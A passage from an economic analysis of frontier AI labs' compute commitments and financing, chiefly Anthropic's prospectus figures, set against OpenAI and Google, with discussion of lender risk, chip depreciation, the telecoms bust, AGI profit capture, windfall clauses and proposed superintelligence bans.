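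The largest total, $895.4 billion, is also the least certain. About $213.8 billion of it covers deals that someone can still cancel, or that depend on a supplier finding money, buildings or permits. The analyst Nick Patience gives two examples. Anthropic can end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a site. Up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find.

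The contracts with the biggest suppliers are much firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum Anthropic must pay at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. These are take-or-pay contracts, so Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a delay in finishing a data centre also delays the payments for it.

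### Can its revenue carry the bill?

The timing of Anthropic's compute payments matters more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The remaining $449 billion is spread over the following 15 years, an average of $30 billion a year.

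The payments average about $106 billion a year over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Even if every customer stayed, sales at that level would not cover the first year's payments of $70.7 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue over those same 12 months will be $193.6 billion if it keeps growing as fast as in the third quarter, and $81.7 billion if growth slows. The commitments would take 37 percent of the higher figure, a smaller share of revenue than Anthropic spent on compute in any quarter of 2026. They would take 87 percent of the lower figure, leaving $11 billion for everything else. Anthropic's other costs, excluding the donation charge, are running at about $23 billion a year, so in that case it would lose about $12 billion.

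Anthropic could afford that for some time. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Its listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although the prospectus provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

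The payments are harder to cover in the later years, averaging $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If Anthropic again spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover them, three times its current rate. It would reach that level by the middle of the period if revenue grew about 50 percent a year. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter alone, so this is much less demanding than the total suggests. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has contracted for, and each new contract will raise the revenue it needs.

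### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay suppliers. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Its commitments to suppliers in the November 2 amendment are about 83 times that amount.

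Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that to meet these commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Kahn reports that it has been offering companies lower token prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts would narrow the gap between what Anthropic owes and what customers have committed to pay it, but the lower prices would reduce its margin.

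So far, customers' freedom to change their spending has helped Anthropic. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier. Their flexible contracts let them increase their spending quickly, and would let them cut it just as quickly.

Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. If those five left, annualized third-quarter revenue would fall from $68 billion to around $51 to $54 billion, while the compute bill stayed the same. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its nine-month revenue, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy, so enforcing the policy would lose it some sales.

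### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are known only from press reports, which put its revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. On those figures, it spent about $2.60 for each dollar it earned.

OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since. Epoch AI (2026) puts its annualized revenue in August 2026 at more than $40 billion, and the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A full year of sales at $40 billion would fall $10 billion short of that bill, even before salaries.

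OpenAI therefore seems to be selling below full cost, and Anthropic only just covers its costs. OpenAI's figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a price war or fast growth is the cause, because nobody outside the company knows how much each model earned relative to its training cost. Both companies also have large future commitments. In September, Parekh compared $750 billion of compute deals at OpenAI with $517 billion at Anthropic.

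A company in this position needs investors to keep believing in it. Google doesn't, because its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. A loss the size of OpenAI's would have reduced that profit by roughly a sixth, ignoring tax. The $180 billion capital budget for 2026 is larger than the 2025 profit, so the spending is substantial even for Google. But Google can also use the data centres for its other businesses.

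Google has also hedged its bet on its own Gemini models. If Anthropic wins the race instead, Google will still have sold it $121.3 billion of cloud computing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has anything comparable to fall back on.

### Buying a year too early

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei explained that a lab can go bankrupt by misjudging the timing of AI progress, even if its other predictions are right. The lab orders compute far in advance and has to pay on schedule even if its growth comes late.

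Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year and expects $180 billion next year. Each dollar it spends on compute, including compute for research, supports two dollars of revenue when customers use all the capacity meant for them. Other costs are $20 billion. The lab can order $90 billion of compute, enough for the growth it expects, or $45 billion. If growth comes late, next year's revenue is still $60 billion.

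| Compute ordered | Growth on time | Growth a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $25 billion profit | $5 billion loss |
| $90 billion | $70 billion profit | $50 billion loss |

The larger order earns more on average if growth is more likely than not to arrive on time. If the chance is 60 percent, a company with $200 billion in the bank might reasonably take that bet, but one with $40 billion might not, because it would have a 40 percent chance of running out of money.

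The faster a lab expects its revenue to grow, the more dangerous a delay in that growth becomes. If a lab commits to spending half of next year's expected revenue on compute and expects revenue to triple, a one-year delay makes the compute bill 150 percent of actual revenue. If it had expected growth of only 50 percent, the bill would be 75 percent of revenue, which would hurt the lab but probably not bankrupt it.

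This calculation changes if a lab believes it is in a race and AGI is close. In the worst case in the table, customers need only a third of the capacity the lab set aside for them. The lab could give the rest to its researchers, who would then have far more compute than those at a cautious rival. It could have its best year of research despite terrible sales, as long as it can keep borrowing.

At the New York Times' DealBook conference in December 2025, Amodei criticised rivals for taking too much risk, saying that some players "are YOLO-ing" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). According to EconoTimes, he also said there that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints.

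But if Anthropic cautiously orders only enough chips for a scenario it expects to beat nine times in ten, it will usually have too few. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that limits on usage or capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent of those using ChatGPT. Kim concludes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was right to buy more.

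Anthropic also paid for caution when it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. It says only that this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. If the premium was 50 percent, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, and caution cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion that quarter. Without that extra cost, Anthropic would have made an operating profit instead of a loss. But the premium is still small next to the $50 billion loss in the example, and Anthropic can stop paying it when demand falls.

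### Who bears the loss if a lab stops paying

A lab can risk other people's money as well as its own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single Anthropic building programme. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such promise and are repaid last.

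Suppose Anthropic stopped paying just after the last chips arrived, with all $34.5 billion still owed, and the chips sold for 40 percent of that, or $13.8 billion. The protected lenders would get the $13.8 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $16.2 billion. The unprotected lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. Broadcom would bear more than three quarters of the $20.7 billion total loss.

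The unprotected lenders therefore charge 8.5 percent interest, while the largest group of protected lenders charges 5.75 percent. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, because the protected lenders are also first in line for repayment. On that group's $24 billion, the gap comes to at most $660 million a year.

The data centres are financed in a similar way. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. A firm called Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

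A bad bet can become a good one for a lab's owners when others bear part of the loss. A bet with a 30 percent chance of gaining $100 billion and a 70 percent chance of losing $50 billion loses $5 billion on average. If lenders and suppliers would bear $30 billion of the $50 billion loss, the owners instead gain $16 billion on average. Lenders charge more for riskier loans, which reduces that gain, but a supplier that wants to sell chips may accept risks that a bank would refuse.

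Some suppliers also own part of the labs they supply. According to inter.capital, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it committed up to $25 billion more, $20 billion of which depends on milestones. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon could therefore supply up to a third of the money that Anthropic pays it. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers the compute.

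Such deals are harmless if Anthropic's customers end up paying the bill. But a fall in demand for Claude would reduce both the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic and the income from Amazon's data centres.

In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. By autumn, smaller suppliers were having more trouble. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out compute, wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to firms without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk benefits if competing suppliers look weak, but bond yields partly support his claim. Patience reports that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15 percent. Epoch AI and Musk could both be right, because the deals that Epoch AI examined were backed by Broadcom or Google.

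### Renting chips to the winner

xAI, owned by Musk's SpaceX, is the best example of how a lab that has fallen behind can recover money. It built two giant clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, for its own models. In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would rent capacity there for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal is worth up to $45 billion, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice.

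The arrangement has since grown. Cape Fear Advisors describe two agreements that together come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. In the third quarter, one customer paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Parekh writes that SpaceX's AI business then drove its first profit as a public company.

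So a firm can fall behind in models and still earn a great deal from the hardware it bought for them. This weakens the claim in the counter-argument that a losing lab is left with nothing but debt. It also reduces how much a lab stands to lose on the bet described in the first argument. In the earlier example, a lab that spent an extra $20 billion for a month's lead needed a prize of $1.2 trillion to break even, on the middle assumption about the odds. If the lab could later recover half the $20 billion by renting out the chips, a prize of $600 billion would be enough.

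However, the 90-day exit means most of the income is not guaranteed. Once the initial period ends, SpaceX can count on only three more months of rent, which is $3.75 billion under the original terms, out of a possible $45 billion. Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX lease first.

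SpaceX also found a tenant because Anthropic needed chips urgently. A lab that falls behind a rival can rent its chips to that rival, but if customers everywhere are buying less AI, its rivals will also have chips to spare.

### Selling the chips, the shares or the company

Chips lose value even while they still work, because newer ones do more for the same money. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a new chip does almost twice as much per dollar as a two-year-old one, so chips bought for $20 billion would be worth about $10 billion after two years and $5 billion after four. A shortage can slow or temporarily reverse the decline, and in 2026 short-term rents for compute rose more than 40 percent above their February low. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, so in a glut some may not be worth running.

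A lab could instead sell shares at a lower price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at close to $1.5 trillion in November, which is about 22 times its annualised revenue. At that valuation, the existing owners would give up 3.2 percent of the company to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. If the valuation fell by 80 percent, to $300 billion, they would give up 14.3 percent, a painful loss but one that would not threaten the company's survival.

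The main danger for a struggling lab is that nobody will buy its shares at any price. Investors know that the lab will soon need more money, and they don't want their $50 billion to go straight to its old suppliers. A lab is therefore safer if it raises money while it is doing well, as Anthropic did in November.

A struggling lab's other option is to be bought, though a buyer need not take the whole company. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. A buyer might prefer to do the same with a larger lab, since buying the company would also mean taking on its contracts. In an American bankruptcy, a company can abandon unwanted contracts, and its suppliers then claim damages alongside the other creditors. Anthropic's creditors would include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are among the few companies rich enough to buy it. They might accept ownership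 in place of what they were owed.

Nobody could take over Anthropic just by buying its shares on the stock market. According to its prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can choose most of the board. These arrangements protect the company's mission, but in a crisis they could slow a sale while its models were losing value.

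### What happened to the fibre builders

The collapse of the telecoms boom in 2001 and 2002 is the closest historical test of what investors get back. Global Crossing had built a fibre network linking several continents, and its market value peaked at about $47 billion in 2000. In January 2002 it filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $22.4 billion and debts of $12.4 billion.

Global Crossing's network kept running. When the company left bankruptcy in December 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of it. At that price, all its shares were worth about $407 million, less than 1 percent of their peak value. The old shareholders got nothing. Level 3, another telecoms company, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including its debt. Demand for the network eventually came, but long after the investors who paid to build it had lost their money.

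A frontier lab in trouble could be worse off in one respect, because chips lose most of their value within a few years. Fibre lasts for decades in the ground, so whoever bought it cheaply could wait for demand to catch up. In the Anthropic programme that Epoch AI examined, about 70 percent of the borrowed money was for chips. The buildings and their grid connections would hold their value much better.

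The starting point in 2026 is better, though. In 2001 most of the new fibre carried no traffic, while in November 2026 Anthropic's customers were complaining that they couldn't get enough capacity. Anthropic also had more money available than it owed for the next two years, and Global Crossing had nothing comparable. Global Crossing's builders were right that people would want far more bandwidth, but they went bankrupt before that demand arrived. A lab could still get into the same trouble if it ordered capacity for growth that came several years late.

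## Whether a winner could collect the prize

Investors in the first lab to reach AGI will profit only if the lab can charge enough for it, for long enough, to cover the cost of developing it.

Smith's comparison with Pascal's Wager was a reply to people who expect a godlike AI to arrive overnight, work for the lab that built it, and end competition. They think it would do this either by making business irrelevant or by beating the lab's rivals, perhaps just by telling the lab how to win. Smith mainly disputes that it could arrive overnight, since nothing so far suggests this. He also points to early leaders that lost their markets, such as Yahoo on the internet and BlackBerry and Nokia in phones.

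Someone who believes the race is winner-takes-all could drop the claim that AGI will arrive overnight and argue instead that self-improving AI would widen a lead of a few months. Phones are a poor guide to that case because a phone cannot design its successor. But the lab would still have to control its AI, turn the wider lead into profit and keep the proceeds.

Smith doubts that Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft are investing in the hope of owning part of a "machine god". A simpler reason to invest is that they sell the labs chips or computing power and can profit whoever wins the race.

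### If every lab's AGI ends up the same

The claim that self-improving AI would make the labs' products alike applies even to the lab that wins. In full, it has five steps.

1. General intelligence is valuable, and labs can sell it.
2. The labs have similar chips and similar training data.
3. Each lab's AI improves its own software until all of them have found methods that work about equally well.
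4. The AI also writes the software that serves customers, so serving costs converge too. The main difference left is the price of electricity and cooling.
5. Labs with the same product and the same costs compete the price down to cost.

The labs' hardware is only roughly similar. Google designs its own chips, and Chinese labs can't freely buy the best ones. A lab with cheaper chips could undercut the others and still make money, although its profit would then come from its lower costs and not from AGI.

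Most of the argument depends on the claim that software converges. But self-improvement could first widen the leader's advantage, and nobody knows whether the gap would then take months or decades to close.

The winner might therefore recover its investment before rivals caught up. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, and earning that in six months of monopoly would have taken $83 billion a month. For Anthropic, valued at nearly $1.5 trillion in November 2026, it would take about $250 billion a month, 44 times its revenue in the third quarter, before any costs. A winner could also use its brief dominance to gain political power and protect its monopoly for much longer, which would let investors recover their money but harm everyone else.

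Defenders of the investment reply that a lab would still have data its rivals lack, such as feedback from millions of users. Bloomberg and other sellers of financial data earn large margins, while the hedge funds that buy the data compete fiercely. Exclusive data is a good reason to expect some profit, but it favours the lab with the most customers, which may not be the one that reached AGI first.

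Another reply is that once AI does all the work, all income will go to owners of capital, including the labs' shareholders. But shares in a company that sells at cost earn nothing. Owners of land and minerals would be safer, because competitors can't easily create more of either. Even they would need records that nobody could forge and courts that still enforced ownership.

### How much innovators have kept

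In a 2004 working paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created for society. Customers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) describes this as society paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

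The 2.2 percent combines two estimates. Innovators kept about 7 percent of the value at first, and this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. The table shows how the overall share changes with each estimate. It assumes that an innovation is worth the same to society every year and discounts later years at 9 percent. These assumptions reproduce Nordhaus's 2.2 percent.

| Share kept at first | Part of that share lost each year | Share kept overall |
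|---|---|---|
| 7% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |

Even a 2.2 percent share of AGI's value could be a fortune. Innovators would earn $1 trillion if AGI were worth about $45 trillion to society, which is a little over a third of one year's world output. Some estimates are far higher. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who reports that the economist Anton Korinek's models put AGI's value between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. At the bottom of that range, innovators would still earn $27.5 trillion.

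But a range that wide doesn't help much in setting a budget. All the innovators, including chipmakers and the companies that build products on AGI, would also have to share the money. The prize is smaller still because it is only what the winner earns beyond what it would have earned in second place. Nordhaus's figure therefore doesn't refute the first argument. But if AGI is a typical innovation, a lab that treats AGI's whole value as its prize overstates the prize at least 45-fold.

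A lab that built AGI might keep a larger share than Nordhaus's figure, which is an average across innovators, some of whom keep much more. A lab can sell a model's answers while keeping its design secret, so competitors can't take the model apart as they could a machine they had bought. That would raise the share the lab keeps at first, though rivals could still train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. The lab could also slow the yearly decline in its share by continuing to release better models. In the table, cutting the yearly loss from 20 to 5 percent roughly doubles the overall share. But leads since GPT-4 have lasted months, so the lab would have to stay ahead for much longer after AGI than any lab has before it.

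The lab could also use AGI itself instead of selling access. Suppose its AI designs a drug that will earn $10 billion. If a drug company does the work with rented AI, and several labs offer equally good AI, the lab might collect only a few million dollars in fees. If the lab owns the drug, it can keep the profit, and a patent lasts 20 years, far longer than any lab's lead has lasted so far. Buying or creating assets that outlast the lead is probably the best way to profit from a short lead. But the lab would also bear the cost, risk and delay of developing the drug.

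### When the money arrives

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations or new rules could shorten this delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI adoption lags decades behind invention in some fields, largely for safety reasons.

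A delay makes a prize less valuable because investors could have earned a return elsewhere while they waited. To find what a future prize is worth today, they divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return they require and t is the number of years. The table shows this calculation for $1 trillion that arrives five years late.

| Required yearly return | Value today |
|---|---|
| 5% | $784 billion |
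| 10% | $621 billion |
| 15% | $497 billion |
| 25% | $328 billion |

A required return of 15 percent a year is not unusual for a risky investment, and at that rate a five-year delay halves the prize's present value. In the earlier example, a lab that spent $20 billion on a one-month lead needed a prize of $1.2 trillion to break even. If the prize arrives five years late, it must be $2.4 trillion.

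Slow adoption reduces the winner's earnings even more when the lead is short. Suppose a lab with no competitors would eventually earn $1 trillion a year from AGI after serving costs. If every customer adopted it at once, a six-month monopoly would earn the lab $500 billion. If adoption instead rose steadily from zero to full over five years, only a tenth of customers would have adopted AGI by the end of the monopoly, and the lab would have earned $25 billion. Rivals could then compete for nearly all of the later sales.

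Some customers adopt AI quickly, though. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Programmers can start using a new model in an afternoon, without regulatory approval. AGI might also fit into existing jobs more easily than current AI does, and so require less reorganisation. Slow change could also help the winner keep its customers, since a company that took two years to rebuild its work around one lab's system might take as long to leave.

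### What governments could take

A ban on superintelligence could eliminate the prize. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore cover AGI as well as ASI.

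Under the bill, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. A lab that won the race could therefore lose its model and its whole business, while the runner-up kept selling weaker AI.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves say AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the labs would lose current sales as well as the prize. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban could leave AGI legal but would block the most likely way for a short lead to become decisive.

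The risk of a ban might not deter investors by itself. With a 5 percent chance each year that a government would ban or seize AGI, a lab that had to wait five years would still have a 77 percent chance of collecting the prize. Discounting at 10 percent a year over the same period would reduce the prize's expected value by more.

A government could also reserve the technology for itself. The United States did this with nuclear energy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Congress didn't allow private companies to own reactors until 1954. American law requires compensation when the government takes private property, so a lab's shareholders might receive the market value of their shares. But a government can restrict who may buy the best model, usually without paying the lab for lost sales.

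Taxes would affect some labs' decisions much more than others'. In the earlier example, a lab spends $10 billion to raise its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by one percentage point, which just breaks even on average. A 50 percent tax on profits cuts the expected gain to $5 billion. But if the lab belongs to a profitable company such as Google, deducting the $10 billion from the company's other taxable income also cuts the cost to $5 billion, so the bet still breaks even. A lab without other profits could use the deduction only if it won or started making money some other way, so it would lose money on average.

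*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. Companies can expect the promise to cost them little because none of them expects to earn that much. Suppose a clause took half of a company's yearly profit above a threshold of 1 percent of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. A lab with a profit of $200 billion would pay nothing, while one with a profit of $3 trillion would pay $900 billion.

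A clause like this hardly changes the reward for ordinary commercial success. It reduces only enormous payoffs, which matter most to someone who would bet heavily on a small chance of winning. But it may do little to calm the race. Tan found that sharing the prize works because the runner-up is guaranteed part of it, and a clause that pays the public gives the runner-up nothing extra. A lab powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also refuse to pay.

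OpenAI once had a limit of this kind. Its backers could receive only a certain return, and any surplus went to its non-profit parent, according to heise's *Investments are donations*. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit then held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The non-profit also gets more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

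The change made an extreme success much more valuable to private investors. Lovely calculates that if OpenAI were worth $30.9 trillion, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of it under the old terms. A 27 percent stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion, although the non-profit's extra shares and any later share sales would reduce that amount.

Anthropic's shareholders have no cap on their returns, but their claim on profits is weaker than that of most shareholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors could therefore give up some of the prize without breaching their duties.

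A catastrophe could destroy every lab's prize at once, yet a 10 percent chance of one reduces the expected prize by only about as much as a year's delay would at a 10 percent discount rate. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and everyone else bears the rest of the harm. On financial grounds alone, a lab therefore has far less reason for caution than the public does. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes.

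### Backers who want more than profit

Some backers may not mind if the winner never collects the prize. OpenAI used to warn on its website that investors could lose everything and should think of an investment as a donation. According to heise, the reason OpenAI gave was that nobody knew what role money would play in a world with AGI. OpenAI also said that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Its current description of its structure no longer includes this warning.

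OpenAI's leaders have also promised benefits for everyone. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes their hopes that AGI will increase abundance, help scientists and create "close to infinite wealth". Altman has said OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" if it succeeded, and that it would not be acceptable for one group to have it all. A very rich investor might reasonably care more about longer life or cures for disease than about another billion dollars.

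But that investor would enjoy the cures whichever lab built AGI, so the cures are a reason to spend more only if the extra money would bring AGI sooner or make it turn out better.

Getting AGI sooner could be very valuable to the world. If AGI would benefit the world by $10 trillion a year, getting it a month sooner is worth about $830 billion. If a lab spends $20 billion to finish a month earlier, and has a one in three chance of being first, it brings the world's first AGI forward by about a third of a month on average. That is worth about $280 billion to the world, which easily exceeds the cost even if the lab makes no profit.

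This calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe. At the discount rate in Gan's model, getting AGI a month sooner makes the world worse off if it raises the chance of losing AGI's whole value by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The backers' belief in abundance therefore justifies the spending only if they also have good reason to think the extra speed adds almost no risk.

Labs that worry about safety can argue that a careful company should win. Suppose a careful lab's AGI would have a 5-percentage-point lower chance of causing a catastrophe than a rival's. Spending that raises the careful lab's chance of winning by one percentage point would then lower the overall risk by 0.05 points. But if rivals respond by hurrying, and this adds more than 0.05 points, the spending increases the overall risk. Every lab can also believe that it is the careful one, though they can't all be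 more careful than their rivals.

Other motives explain the spending without justifying it. Cafe Hayek mentions Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators work for so little because they are too optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) adds that the hope of fame partly makes up for the small financial reward. Both optimism and the hope of fame may help society, since people who expected to keep only 2 percent of the value they create might otherwise invest too little in new ideas. But an investor who spends because of a mistaken forecast would stop on discovering the mistake. An executive who spends to gain fame or influence benefits personally, while shareholders and lenders supply most of the money.

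People can give away their own money for any of these reasons, but most of the labs' money now comes from others. Anthropic at least told shareholders in its prospectus that it would balance their interests against a public purpose, but its lenders expect repayment with interest. In September 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that even if AI development had to slow down, the company would base its next steps on strong returns on investment, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI首席财务官安抚市场*. Investors who put in money on that basis have not agreed to donate it.
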